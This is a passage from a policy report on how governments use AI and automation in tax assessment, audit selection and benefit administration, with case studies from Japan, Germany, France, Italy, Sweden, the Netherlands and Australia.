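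A stronger study would give the assistant to a random half of an office's staff, record how long each case takes, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing who had used it. Even without random selection, the agency could have compared the ministries that got Gennai early with those that got it late, if all of them had recorded processing times for the same kinds of work beforehand. The environment ministry and the police agency had access by March 2026, while the health and labor ministry had to wait until at least June.

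The data for such comparisons are often missing. GovTech Tokyo, a foundation that supports digitization in the capital, argues in *Indicators and Data Use for Administrative Digital Transformation and Municipal Efficiency* (2026) that governments tend to count the systems they have introduced or the procedures they have put online, because measuring the effects creates extra work for busy staff. It proposes using the logs and application data that offices already produce. Logs can show when an application arrived and when the decision went out, but somebody would still have to review a sample of cases to check whether the decisions were right.

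Checking will become harder as assistants turn into agents. On October 20, 2026, after the staff survey had closed, Gennai gained tools that can carry out dozens or hundreds of steps in a row. Officials can write down their procedures, criteria and exceptions as "skills" for an agent to follow, and the Digital Agency wants ministries to share them. Its rules require officials to stay involved rather than just accept the output, and the new tools show the web pages and files behind an answer. That helps an official check a two-page letter, but after a job of two hundred steps, the official has to either trust most of the steps or use up the time the agent saved by repeating them. The agency plans a second survey for around January 2027, when staff will have had about three months with the agents.

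## Tax: automatic assessment and the choice of whom to audit

In tax offices, software sometimes issues the decision itself, whereas an official who drafts a letter with an AI assistant still signs it. Income tax is easier to automate than most government work because the law reduces much of it to arithmetic, and because employers, banks and pension funds already report what many people earn. Tax agencies also use software to help choose whom to audit, by predicting who has declared too little. Machine learning matters more for this than for automatic assessment, which depends mainly on good data and fixed rules.

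### Assessment without an official

Suppose a retired woman in Germany has a pension and rents out a small flat. Her pension fund and health insurer send their figures to the tax office, and she can load these into her online return. She adds the rent and submits the return, and a program works out what she owes. A risk filter then checks the return for anything unusual and sends it to an official if, for example, her repair costs are five times last year's. If nothing stands out, she gets her tax notice without an official reading the return.

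In Germany, 12.9% of income tax assessments were fully automatic in 2022, 14.3% in 2023 and 16.7% in 2024, according to a government answer to parliament (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024*, 2025). Tax offices lost 0.7% of their staff over those years, and about 6,900 posts, roughly one in fifteen, were unfilled in 2024. Four in five income tax returns already arrive electronically, so paper isn't the main obstacle to automation.

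The 16.7% probably overstates the work saved, because the returns that pass the filter tend to be the easy ones. An agency can also raise its automatic share just by loosening the filter. To tell whether a higher share is an improvement, tax offices would have to recheck a random sample of the returns that passed and count the mistakes.

In Baden-Württemberg, automation appears to have offset only part of the recent growth in income tax cases. The number of cases rose by 13.7% between 2022 and 2024, while the share assessed automatically rose from 12.6% to 15.9%, according to the state finance ministry's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). If those shares apply to all cases, automation handled about 227,000 of the 563,000 additional cases, and officials still handled 9% more cases than two years earlier.

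The average processing time also fell, from 63 days in 2023 to 50 in 2024, but automation can directly explain only a little of this. The automatic share rose by three percentage points, so even if those extra returns had gone from 63 days to none, that would account for only about two of the 13 days. Automation may have given officials more time for the other returns, but the number they handled fell by only about 1%.

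Hesse has gone further. In a pilot in Kassel, selected taxpayers receive a finished assessment without filing a return, as Pappelbaum (2025) reports in *Steuererklärung ohne eigenes Zutun*. The tax office can do this because it already has much of the relevant data on employees and pensioners. An association that helps people with their income tax supports the idea but warns of possible disadvantages for taxpayers. One risk is that the woman may pay too much if she accepts the assessment without checking it, because the office knows her pension but not her medical bills.

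From mid-2026, Germany's tax portal was also due to copy details from people's earlier returns into new ones, with their consent (Logan, *2026 ELSTER update will auto-fill German tax declarations*).

None of this requires machine learning, and even the risk filter can be a list of written rules. Simpler tax law would allow more automation, because every deduction that depends on facts only the taxpayer knows gives her a reason to file a return and an official a reason to check it. Replacing those deductions with a flat allowance would remove both reasons, though it would be less fair to people with unusually high costs.

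### Ranking taxpayers for audit

Audits take far more work than assessments, so agencies can audit only a small share of returns. A predictive model can help them choose which ones. Developers train it on past audits to predict from the declared figures how much extra tax each audit found. The model then ranks the remaining returns by how much extra tax it estimates an audit would find.

The OECD found that AI is used less in tax administration than in public services, but every tax office in Japan uses AI models, which the National Tax Agency describes in *Use of AI at the National Tax Agency* (2026). One model uses returns, accounts, past audits and reports from third parties to score each taxpayer's risk of having undeclared income. Another predicts how a company is likely to have cheated, for example by hiding sales or inflating expenses, so that inspectors know where to look first. Officials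 combine the score with other information and decide whether to audit. They investigate the most suspicious taxpayers in depth and send letters to many others whose returns seem to contain simple mistakes.

Japan's results are good but hard to attribute to AI. The Japan Times (2024) reported that income tax investigations produced a record ¥139.8 billion in additional tax in the year to June 2024, which the tax agency credited partly to the "full-fledged" use of AI. That was 2.2% more than the year before, and the next year's total rose another 2.4% to a record ¥143.1 billion. These increases did not exceed inflation, and the agency notes that not every audit involved AI.

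Regional results vary even though the regional bureaus all report using AI to select cases. In the year to June 2025, the Tokyo bureau collected a record amount of additional income tax, while the Osaka bureau fell short of its previous year's record. The Nagoya bureau found ¥110.8 billion in undeclared income, down from ¥122.2 billion. All three contacted many more people, mostly through quick checks rather than field audits:

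| Bureau | Audits and quick checks, year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Share that found a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 163,000 | 189,000 | 47%, then 48% |
| Nagoya | 92,000 | 117,000 | 42%, then 42% |
| Osaka | 84,000 | 114,000 | 52%, then 49% |

The bureaus found nothing wrong in about half of these contacts. But the share that did reveal a problem barely changed as the bureaus contacted many more taxpayers. That is a modest achievement, since one would expect the share to fall as they move on to less suspicious returns. A letter also burdens an honest taxpayer much less than an audit.

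Company audits look more promising for a shrinking agency. In the year to June 2025, inspectors carried out 7.4% fewer field audits but found 6.6% more tax, or 15.4% more per audit (National Tax Agency, December 2025). However, the undeclared income they found fell by 15.8%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the tax figure includes consumption tax, which a company can underpay without hiding any profit. Whether the choice of companies to audit improved therefore depends on the measure used.

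### France's data mining

France has relied heavily on data mining since 2016, and its audit court has examined the results in unusual detail. A central unit of 30 people compares tax returns with other data and statistical estimates. For example, it checks the declared sale price of a house against a value estimated from its location, size and number of rooms. Every quarter, the unit sends lists of suspicious cases to local tax offices, where officials decide which to audit. The tax authority (DGFiP) says this freed 500 posts for other work.

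The data-mining lists are fairly accurate but bring in little money. According to the Cour des comptes' *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale* (2025), 65% of the income tax cases flagged in 2023 led to additional tax. Data mining accounted for 44% of all audits that year but only 13.8% of the tax and penalties charged. Those audits led to an average charge of €3,473, compared with €16,676 for audits that local officials had chosen.

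This comparison somewhat understates the software's performance. If an official had already opened a case, the authority doesn't credit it to data mining, even if the algorithm would have found it too. The lists mostly concern small, specific errors that officials can check from their desks, while local officials also act on tips from the police and other agencies. The local average also includes the country's largest companies, which data mining doesn't cover. Without them, the average falls to €13,056.

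The most important missing figure is the number of hours spent on each audit, which nobody records. At €3,473 against €13,056, a data-mined audit earns more per hour only if it takes less than about 27% as long. The Cour des comptes thinks these cases are probably quick and may free time for harder ones. The authority has kept expanding data mining without this figure. In 2025 data mining accounted for 57.3% of audits of businesses and 63.1% of audits of individuals, according to a July 2026 report by the legislator Mathilde Feld for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

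The number of staff working on tax audits fell by 19% between 2015 and 2024. Audits and related checks yielded €20.1 billion in 2024, down from €21.2 billion in 2015, while total tax revenue grew by 44%. These figures could mean that fewer people are doing nearly the same work, or that enforcement is falling behind the economy. At a finance committee hearing in July 2026, a speaker rejected the idea that AI makes up for the staff cuts, citing the low yields of data mining. Those yields can't settle the question without data on the hours staff spent on the cases, which is missing.

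France's best-known tax AI is used to find undeclared swimming pools, since a pool raises a home's property tax. The software identifies pools in aerial photographs and compares them with tax records. The tax authority, the DGFiP, says that an official checks each result and that it asks the owner to declare the pool before charging the tax. A 2022 trial in nine departments found 20,000 undeclared pools, worth €4.4 million a year in tax plus €5.7 million in back taxes. The authority had hoped for €130 million.

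The project may still be worthwhile, even though the target was unrealistic. The nine departments have nearly a fifth of mainland France's taxed pools, so similar results nationwide would bring in about €22 million a year. The contract with Google and the IT firm Capgemini was worth €12 million, according to The Connexion's *French tax office to use Google aerial photos to spot undeclared pools*. Staff also have to check the results. An earlier Assemblée nationale report found that this work fell to land surveyors, whose numbers had dropped by 29.4% in ten years.

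### Why past audits mislead

Models trained on past audits can be badly wrong about who cheats, because officials didn't choose those audits at random. Suppose a town has 1,000 cafés, of which 10% cheat on their taxes, and 1,000 online sellers, of which 30% do. Inspectors audit 100 cafés where they have seen full tables but few receipts, and catch 50 cheats. They also audit ten online sellers without such evidence, and catch three. A model trained on these audits would estimate that 50% of cafés and 30% of online sellers cheat. Inspectors who relied on it would audit more cafés, although online sellers cheat three times as often.

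The model goes wrong because the inspectors' hint about the empty tills isn't in the data. In statistical terms, it learns

E[evasion | data, audited]

when the agency needs

E[evasion | data].

Among returns that look the same in the data, audited and unaudited taxpayers evade the same amount on average only if officials' choice of whom to audit had nothing to do with how much each taxpayer evaded. If past audits were mostly of cafés, following the advice of a model trained on them can make the problem worse, because the new audits add still more data on cafés and almost none on online sellers.

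Random audits solve this. If inspectors pick 100 cafés and 100 online sellers at random, they should find about 10 cheats among the cafés and 30 among the sellers. An agency can train a model on such audits or use them to correct one trained on ordinary audits. Random audits also show how much evasion there is overall. In France, the Cour des comptes writes that nobody can say whether the total is nearer €30 billion or €130 billion.

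In 2022, France audited 539 randomly chosen businesses to estimate how much value-added tax it was losing. Of these audits, 23.7% found errors, compared with 33.6% of targeted audits. The amounts corrected averaged €17,592 for the random audits and €131,700 for the targeted ones. The tax authority decided not to repeat the exercise because of the low yield. If each random audit had replaced an average targeted one, France would have given up about €61 million, but the loss would be smaller if an agency replaced only its least promising audits. The sample also included only about 128 businesses with errors, too few to train a detailed model.

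Australia, Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States accept the cost of random audits and combine them with targeted ones. Random audits work less well for corporate tax, because a few large companies pay most of it and a random sample may contain hardly any of them.

Italy's tax agency had no random audits, so Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used delayed audits instead in *Refining public policies with machine learning* (2025). They had about 19 million tax returns from sole proprietors and the results of some 258,000 audits. Italian officials have five years to audit a return, and the return can't change during that time. If they pass over a return for three years and then audit it, the result therefore shows what an earlier audit would have found.

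The researchers trained a model called a random forest, which averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, on 80% of the audited returns and tested it on the rest. They ranked the audits from the first three years after filing by predicted evasion, removed the bottom 10%, and calculated what would have happened with different replacements:

| Replacement for the least promising 10% of audits | Evasion detected | Evasion recovered |
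|---|---|---|
| None | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Later audits that the model ranked highest | +39% | +29% |
| The model's top choices from all returns, including unaudited ones | +83% | +65% |

The results in the first row are the most reliable because the researchers knew what the removed audits had found. The bottom 9% of audits recovered less than the €1,700 that an audit costs the agency. The 39% gain also rests on actual audit results, but officials had chosen all of those later audits. The 83% figure is speculative because it relies on the model's predictions for people nobody ever audited, where selection bias could be worst.

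The study is a simulation on tax returns for 2007 to 2009, not a trial in which inspectors used the model. It is still stronger evidence than Japan's record tax totals, because it compares different choices of whom to audit under the same law and the same number of audits.

### What machine learning adds

Much of the Italian gain came simply from using the data systematically. A simple linear regression, a method far older than machine learning, raised detected evasion by 31%, compared with 39% for the random forest. The regression raised recovered evasion by 26%, and the random forest raised it by 29%.

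Better data can matter more than a better model. French data mining did badly on inheritance tax partly because the algorithm lacked information from notaries. It flagged heirs for not filing a declaration when the deceased's marriage contract had left everything to the surviving spouse, so no tax was due.

The same data can prevent the errors that algorithms find. France's most accurate lists flag people suspected of incorrectly carrying over a tax reduction for rental property from earlier years, and 93% of these flags led to a tax increase. Filling in the right figure automatically would prevent many of these mistakes and the need to audit them. Since 2019, French employers have also deducted income tax directly from wages, which the OECD credits with reducing mistakes and discouraging people from hiding income.

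Digitization without AI can fail too. Feld's report for the Assemblée nationale cites the audit court's finding that a new online service for property owners lost the French state €1.3 billion in revenue. That is more than a hundred times what the pool trial brought in.

### What should an audit achieve?

A model needs a goal, and different goals select different people. Suppose an agency has 100 hours left for audits and three kinds of cases to choose from. The numbers are invented:

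| Case | Hours | Evasion found | Tax recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner who forgot to declare some rent | 1 | €300 | €300 |
| Restaurant that hides cash sales | 20 | €8,000 | €4,000 |
| Shell company about to go bankrupt | 100 | €60,000 | €5,000 |

The agency recovers the most money per hour by contacting 100 pensioners, which brings in €30,000. It finds the most evasion by auditing the shell company, but recovers only €5,000. If it wants everyone to face some risk of an audit, it has to divide its time among all three groups, which recovers less money per hour than the first option and finds less evasion than the second.

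In Italy, Battaglini and colleagues found the same conflict between detecting evasion and recovering money. Using the model to choose audits for detected evasion raised detection by 39% and recovery by 10%, while using it to choose audits for recovery raised detection by 8% and recovery by 29%. To be cautious, they counted nothing as recovered when people appealed, didn't respond or paid only in part, which happened in about half of the audits.

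Equal treatment can also reduce the amount of evasion detected. When the researchers let the model replace an audit only with one of another taxpayer in the same income group, the gain in detected evasion fell from 39% to 18%. The same happened when they kept the mix of business sectors unchanged. But fairness and revenue don't always conflict. The American Bar Foundation's *Modernizing Tax Administration with Predictive Algorithms* reports that older selection methods in the United States disproportionately picked Black taxpayers even when other audits would have found more unpaid tax.

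Tax agencies were choosing whom to audit long before they had AI. In 2024, Germany audited 29.6% of its large businesses and 0.7% of its smallest ones. At those rates, a large business can expect an audit about every three and a half years, and a corner shop about every 150 years. The average audit of a large business found €242,000, roughly ten times the average for a very small business. Auditing large businesses more often therefore makes sense if the aim is revenue, but it may seem unfair to an honest shopkeeper whose competitor cheats.

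Battiston, Gamba and Santoro, in *Optimizing Tax Administration Policies with Machine Learning*, propose measuring a model by the social welfare lost through its prediction errors. This measure would include harms that revenue figures leave out, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give to the harm of wrongly auditing an honest person.

Legislatures have mostly not made these choices in the cases described here. Italy comes closest. A legislative decree, which the government issues with parliament's authorization, directs the tax agency to pursue the highest possible tax compliance. But it doesn't specify whether detecting evasion or recovering the evaded tax matters more. The researchers derived both goals from the decree and confirmed them with agency officials.

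In Germany, the federal finance ministry and the states agreed on 153 enforcement targets for 2025. A federal law provides for such agreements, but the ministries set the numbers. Members of the Bundestag received a list after asking for it, but the government wouldn't give them each state's automatic assessment rate without the states' consent. In Japan, the tax agency built its own models to score the risk of undeclared income.

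France's parliament sets some of the tax authority's performance goals through the budget, but the goal of basing half of all audits on data mining came from agreements on the authority's objectives and resources. The shift toward high-yield cases appears in circulars from the authority's director general. The 50% goal began as a way to get reluctant inspectors to use the data-mining lists. The share of audits based on data mining passed 50% for businesses in 2022 and for individuals in 2024. When the audit court reported in December 2025, the authority regarded 50% as more of a ceiling than a minimum, although both shares were already above it. Feld's report proposes a firm cap of 50%, but only as a recommendation.

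## Benefits and social services: deciding claims and looking for fraud

Like tax offices, benefit agencies use software to calculate amounts and pick out suspicious cases, but their mistakes affect people with less money to fall back on. A shopkeeper who goes through a needless audit loses a few days' work, while a mother whose childcare money stops may have to give up her job to look after her child.

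### A claim, step by step

The retired woman's claim for a top-up to her small pension may go through seven steps, only some of which involve software that learns from data.

| Step | Usual kind of system | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Rule-based automation that fills in known data | She never applies, because she doesn't know she can |
| Reading documents | Text recognition trained on data | A rent of €480 becomes €430 |
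| Eligibility check | Rule-based automation | The program uses last year's income limit |
| Decision | Rule-based automation for simple approvals, officials for the rest | An official approves a wrong result without looking |
| Payment | Rule-based automation | The money goes to a closed account |
| Later control | Data matching or a predictive model | The system flags her as a likely fraudster |
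| Appeal | Officials and judges, perhaps with an AI assistant | Nobody tells her what she has to disprove |

Some claims, such as those for long-term care, also need a home visit.

Agencies can sometimes complete most of the application for the claimant. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, by Considine, McGann and colleagues, gives the example of Dutch child benefit. Each child gets a number at birth registration, which the agency uses to collect the necessary data and prepare a claim. The parents only have to check the claim, and an algorithm then decides whether they are eligible.

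Reading paper forms is harder to automate than it sounds. Tama, a city in Tokyo Prefecture, tested text recognition with software robots on three tasks. According to Japan's interior ministry, the city expected the yearly work to fall from 525 to 264 hours, but two of the three tasks took longer per case than before. In a trial in Chiba, text recognition was 96.26% accurate. If that is the rate per field and errors are independent, a 20-field form would be read without a mistake only 47% of the time (0.9626²⁰), so somebody still has to check it. These trials date from around 2020, and newer models read handwriting better.

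### Nursery places in Japan

Japanese parents who want a place in a licensed nursery apply to their municipality, which gives each child a priority score. The criteria vary but often include the parents' working hours, whether siblings already attend a nursery and whether grandparents could help. In the simplest procedure, which *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) describes, the child with the highest score gets their family's first choice. The next child gets their family's favorite among the nurseries that still have room, and so on down the list.

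Siblings complicate the allocation of nursery places. A family may want two places in the same nursery or none at all, so the older child takes a place only if the younger one also gets in, and the result affects every family ranked below them. Staff used to work through these combinations by hand. Fujitsu developed a program based on game theory that found an allocation for about 8,000 children in the city of Saitama in a few seconds.

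The program, which sellers and ministries call AI, is closer to rule-based automation because it searches for an allocation that fits the municipality's written priorities.

The software saves time, but less than the headline figures suggest. The interior ministry advertised that it had replaced 1,500 hours of work in Saitama with a few seconds. But according to the same document, the work took about 1,050 hours and would probably fall to about 500. The software does the matching, but not the rest of the selection work. In the Tokyo ward of Suginami, matching took about 600 staff hours a year, roughly 40% of the selection work, so about 900 hours would remain even if the software cut matching time to zero.

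The ward of Itabashi reported that the allocation had taken 13 officials 12 days and now took them five days, saving about 1,400 hours. But 13 people working eight hours a day for 12 days would work only 1,248 hours, so the reported saving is larger than the whole original job unless they worked a lot of overtime. Parents also learn the result sooner. Ikeda, a city of about 104,000, sent its notices about three weeks earlier.

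Much of the remaining work is paperwork. In late 2024, Mitsubishi UFJ Research and Consulting surveyed Japan's municipalities about nursery admissions. Of the 1,377 that answered, 47% said overtime rose by about 20 hours or more at the peak of the admissions season. The heaviest tasks they named were checking applications, chasing parents for missing information, typing paper forms into a computer, calculating scores and allocating places. The researchers had expected interviews and negotiations with nurseries to be the heaviest.

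In Suginami's test on 2019 applications, the program produced almost the same allocation as the staff had. It couldn't handle some siblings who applied together or some children with disabilities, so staff kept those cases. Toyohashi began a trial in July 2025 and aims to match the manual result completely and cut the allocation time by more than 95%, according to BabyTech.jp. A complete match would reproduce any mistakes the staff made, so it would be better to check both results against the written rules.

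Someone still has to write those rules. Koriyama, a city of about 328,000, used to give no extra points to children who applied for daycare together with a sibling. The city then added some, choosing the number after seeing simulations of different values. In *Daycare Matching with Siblings*, Kuno, Moriwaki and Takenami (2026) used the 2025 applications to estimate who gained from the change. Two of the three work for CyberAgent, which has supplied the city's matching software since 2025.

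They measured families' gains and losses in kilometers of travel to the nursery. For a typical family, having children in two different nurseries was as bad as traveling an extra 4.61 km, on top of the actual detour. In their simulation, the new points gave families with two applicants a benefit worth 1.21 km on average, while families applying for a child without siblings lost 0.09 km. The average gain across all families was 0.03 km.

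A larger bonus would have raised average welfare further. In the simulation, the bonus values that maximized average welfare would raise the share of two-child families who got places together from 76.6% to 85.2%, but lower the share of children without siblings who got a place from 77.1% to 75.6%. It is a value judgment how many only children should lose a place so that other families can have a single school run, and the city chose a smaller bonus.

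The application form doesn't let a family say whether it would rather have one child in its first choice and the other in its second, or both in the second. The software applies a standard rule instead, which parents can't easily see. Kuno and colleagues note that the city's materials for applicants don't explain in detail how the algorithm uses their answers.

More of this work will soon move online. A national platform for nursery applications was due to start operating in fiscal 2026 and should save staff some typing.

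### Social assistance in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a Swedish municipality of about 40,000 people, was the first in the country to let software decide claims for social assistance, the last safety net for people without enough money to live on. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation*, new applicants meet a caseworker and then reapply every month. A rule-based program compares their income and expenses with the previous month's and with records from seven agencies. If their situation has changed significantly, the program passes the claim to a caseworker. Caseworkers also handle all refusals.

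The municipality reports in the OECD's *New ways of providing social support through process automation* that processing time fell from ten days to one. Most of that improvement came before the program decided any claims. Ranerup and Henriksen report in *Value positions viewed through the lens of automated decision-making* that 97% of applicants already got a decision within a day in 2015. By then the town had simplified the process, set up a help desk and put the form online. The program only began to decide social assistance claims on a larger scale in spring 2017.

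By August 2017 the program handled about 70% of applications with some help from caseworkers. It decided 41% of those, or about 29% of all applications, and the share then stayed at about that level. *Handling welfare support with RPA* (Schlyter, 2018), written by someone who worked for the municipality, reports monthly figures in which the program calculated the amount in 63% to 79% of cases but decided and paid in 26% to 37%. AlgorithmWatch later put the share decided by the program at about one in three.

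The number of caseworkers fell from 11 to three, according to the Eticas Foundation. This can't be counted as eight salaries saved, because the town had also moved social assistance to its labor market department and wanted staff to focus on getting people into work. Spending on social assistance fell from 39.2 million kronor in 2016 to 34.9 million in 2017, and the number of people who left it for work or study rose from 369 to 450. These changes can't be credited to the program, because the push toward work happened at the same time.

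Error rates would be more informative about the program than any of these figures, but the municipality's account doesn't include them. The municipality could have calculated them from its staff's checks. A manager told Ranerup and Henriksen that staff normally checked every tenth application and had checked all of them one February.

The best evidence on whether automation made Trelleborg's decisions harsher comes from four other medium-sized municipalities. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, compared 400 cases from before such software was introduced with 400 from after. The later decisions were far less generous, especially for needs outside the national standard amount, but the researchers found no significant link between the software and the outcomes. The municipalities may have become stricter for other reasons, or adopted the software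 as part of a stricter policy. A comparison with similar towns that didn't automate would help separate these explanations.

Social workers were divided over the Trelleborg model. When Kungsbacka introduced it in 2018, 12 of the town's 16 social workers quit in protest, although the town hadn't automated its decisions. They objected to both the software and the move to the labor department, and they feared that a focus on work would hide problems such as neglected children. Trelleborg replied that every recipient gets an individual assessment because a caseworker sees them at the start and whenever something changes.

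It was unclear whether Trelleborg was allowed to do this. Most authorities believed that Swedish law let state agencies, but not municipalities, automate decisions, and parliament only settled the matter in 2022 by changing the law. The town also refused to give a journalist the program's code, calling it a trade secret, until a court ordered its release. The code contained 136,000 lines of rules and, by mistake, the names and social security numbers of about 250 people. Spanish judges later ordered the release of the code for BOSCO, a program that decides on energy subsidies.

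### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a predictive model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International investigated the model in 2021 and objected that officials didn't learn why an application had scored so high. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

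This explains why officials checked some families more than others. The checks ruined so many families mainly because of the law and the way officials applied it. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill, the tax authority took back the entire allowance. A mother who had received €9,000 and was €200 short on her own contribution had to repay the full €9,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

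Officials also often didn't believe the parents. They stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected the families' childminding agency, a step that required no algorithm. They asked for documents without explaining what was missing, and people they labeled as deliberate cheats could lose the right to repay in installments.

Giest and Klievink (2022), in *More than a digital system*, found that the tax authority's organization changed only gradually while the work of individual officials changed radically, which led to faulty decisions. Without the model, officials would have checked different families, but the families they did check would have fared just as badly. (The model is easy to confuse with SyRI, a separate Dutch fraud detection system that a court stopped in 2020.)

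Elected politicians and judges also played a part, so this was not a simple case of technocratic rule. Parliament had passed the law, and many of its members wanted a tougher line on fraud after a 2013 scandal over Bulgarian gangs who had claimed Dutch allowances. The model's use of nationality was hidden, but the all-or-nothing recoveries followed from a statute that judges had upheld. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed all three branches of government.

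The tax authority had long said that the law left it no choice. The government apologized, promised affected parents at least €30,000 each and resigned in January 2021. In 2022 the government admitted that institutional racism had existed at the tax authority.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI. As Considine and colleagues explain, it matched people's benefits against their income tax records, spread each person's annual earnings evenly over the year and sent debt notices without anyone checking them.

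A simplified example shows what is wrong with that. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for half the year and earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. Then she loses her job and correctly claims the full $500 for the other 13, or $6,500 in total. Her annual earnings are $26,000, so the average is $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only

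500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

The system therefore calculates that she should have received 13 × 50 = $650 and bills her $5,850, although she owes nothing.

The Australian program did the sums correctly, but the benefit depended on what people earned each fortnight, which an annual average can't show. The Australian authority acted unlawfully, whereas a harsh law supported the Dutch authority's actions for years.

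The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Claimants had to show that their original declarations were correct, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The agency gave them few details of how it had calculated the debt, and those who phoned faced long waits. An official who had to check each case would probably have noticed the woman's empty months, but the government wanted to save money on such checks.

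The department first argued that it used averages only when people failed to supply better information. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. By then the scheme had raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people. The government refunded what they had paid, and a royal commission found in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation.

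The US state of Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. It introduced an automated fraud detection system and let go about a third of the staff who dealt directly with claimants, as Giest and Klievink describe. The state later reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings the system had made without human involvement and found 93% of them wrong. It then had to create new posts to oversee the system.

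Even so, Australia planned an online employment service that would go further than most benefit offices. Software would write job seekers' activity plans and give them demerit points if they did not show they had followed the plans. Points above certain thresholds would lead to penalties. This is consistent with *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, in which Putri and Syahrina reviewed 21 studies and found that automation reduced officials' discretion more in employment services than in social welfare, where cases are harder to standardize.

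### Fraud models in Sweden and Denmark

Even a fairly accurate fraud model will mostly flag honest people if fraud is rare. Suppose 200 out of 10,000 claimants cheat. A model that catches 80% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 160 cheats and 490 honest people, so about three in four of those flagged are honest. That may be acceptable if a flag only leads an official to take a quick look at the file, but it is much worse if the agency stops payments before anyone checks.

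Sweden's Social Insurance Agency pays a benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child, and it used machine learning to select which claims to investigate. In 2018 the government's social insurance inspectorate concluded that the model didn't treat people equally, but the agency rejected the analysis as flawed. In 2024 the journalists' group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* analyzed data on more than 6,000 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017, some of them chosen at random. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency responded that its system was lawful and that publishing details would help people get around it.

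Disputes like this are hard to settle, partly because people mean different things by equal treatment. Take two groups of 1,000 claimants, with invented numbers:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Claims flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged claims with errors | 100 | 50 |
| Correct claims flagged | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

People in group A who made no mistake are more than twice as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in group B. An agency can still argue that the model is fair, because in each group, half of its flags are justified and it catches half of the errors. When the groups' real error rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalize all of these measures, so someone has to decide which matters most.

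Amnesty International reported in 2024 that Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, used up to 60 models to select people for fraud checks. One flags people who claim to be single but may have a partner, since some benefits are higher for single people. Another checks for ties to other countries and uses citizenship as a factor. Amnesty argued that this exposes migrants and people who live in unusual households to unfair suspicion. Because the agency gave Amnesty only partial documentation, the report is evidence of a risk but doesn't measure how many people the models wrongly flagged. The agency rejected the criticism, arguing that citizenship is not sensitive personal data and denying that it scored people's social behavior in a way that EU law prohibits.

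### Japan's child-abuse tool

Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about ¥1 billion on a tool to help child welfare centers decide whether to take a child away from an abusive home. In tests it was wrong in about 60% of cases, according to MLex, and the agency postponed its introduction. According to Unseen Japan, which puts the failure rate at 62%, the tool was probably a machine learning model. The agency blamed the errors on a lack of data. It still wants to use AI to reduce paperwork at the centers.

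More data might not have been enough. Once a center removes a child, nobody finds out what would have happened at home, just as a tax office never learns what it would have found in an audit it didn't carry out. It would also help to know how often experienced social workers disagree about the same cases, because a failure rate of 60% is hard to interpret without a human comparison. The agency spent ¥1 billion on a tool that failed, but it tested the tool before using it on real families and so avoided a scandal like Robodebt, which Australia had not tested properly before using it.

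Mie prefecture was already using a different tool when a girl there died from abuse in 2023. The software had indicated that protective custody was unnecessary. Staff later discovered that she had been absent from day care for a long time, but nobody had tried to contact her mother. The governor called the tool's figures "nothing more than a yardstick". The prefecture may have meant staff to use them that way, but a low figure also gives an overloaded official a reason to move on to the next case. The prefecture proposed visiting every child its centers supervise, which would take the staff time that such tools are supposed to save.

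### Mistakes without software

Officials also wrongly refuse people. In Britain, officials decide claims for the main disability benefit, and in recent years tribunals have ruled for the claimant in well over half of the appeals they heard. This doesn't mean most refusals are wrong, because people who appeal tend to have better cases than people who don't, but many people with good cases never appeal.

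Many more people never claim. The German Institute for Economic Research estimated in 2019 that about 60% of older people entitled to a top-up to a small pension didn't apply. Out of 100 people like the woman in the example, about 40 would apply. If officials wrongly refused 5% of those applicants, two people would miss out because of the error, compared with about 60 who never applied.

Suppose the pension office filled in the claims itself, as the Dutch do for child benefit, and 80 of the 100 people confirmed them. Even if the new system wrongly refused 10%, twice the old rate, 72 people would get their money instead of 38. On that count, a more error-prone system could still be a large improvement. (It would also do more for people who don't know their rights than the AI tools that now write claims for those who do.)

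However, every mistake has equal weight in this count. Someone who never knew about a benefit misses money she could have had, but a false demand for €9,000 may cause someone to lose her home. It therefore makes sense to accept more errors from software that pays people than from software that takes money back. Trelleborg's program comes close to this because it can approve claims but not refuse them.

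The information the software needs also matters. Dutch child benefit doesn't depend on income, so a birth record provides most of what the agency needs. The Dutch childcare allowance depended on the parents' income, their working hours, the hours of care and proof that they had paid their share. Many parents received both, and they only had to confirm a form the state had filled in for child benefit but had to produce receipts years later for the childcare allowance.

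## Health and long-term care

Aging adds more work to health and long-term care than to any other public service, and much of that work is physical. Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.72 million by 2040, according to the health ministry. Doctors use AI to read medical images and write records, and governments are testing it as a way to assess who needs care. Nursing homes use robots and sensors. These tools save time for different people, so time saved in one job may not ease a shortage in another.

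### Reading mammograms

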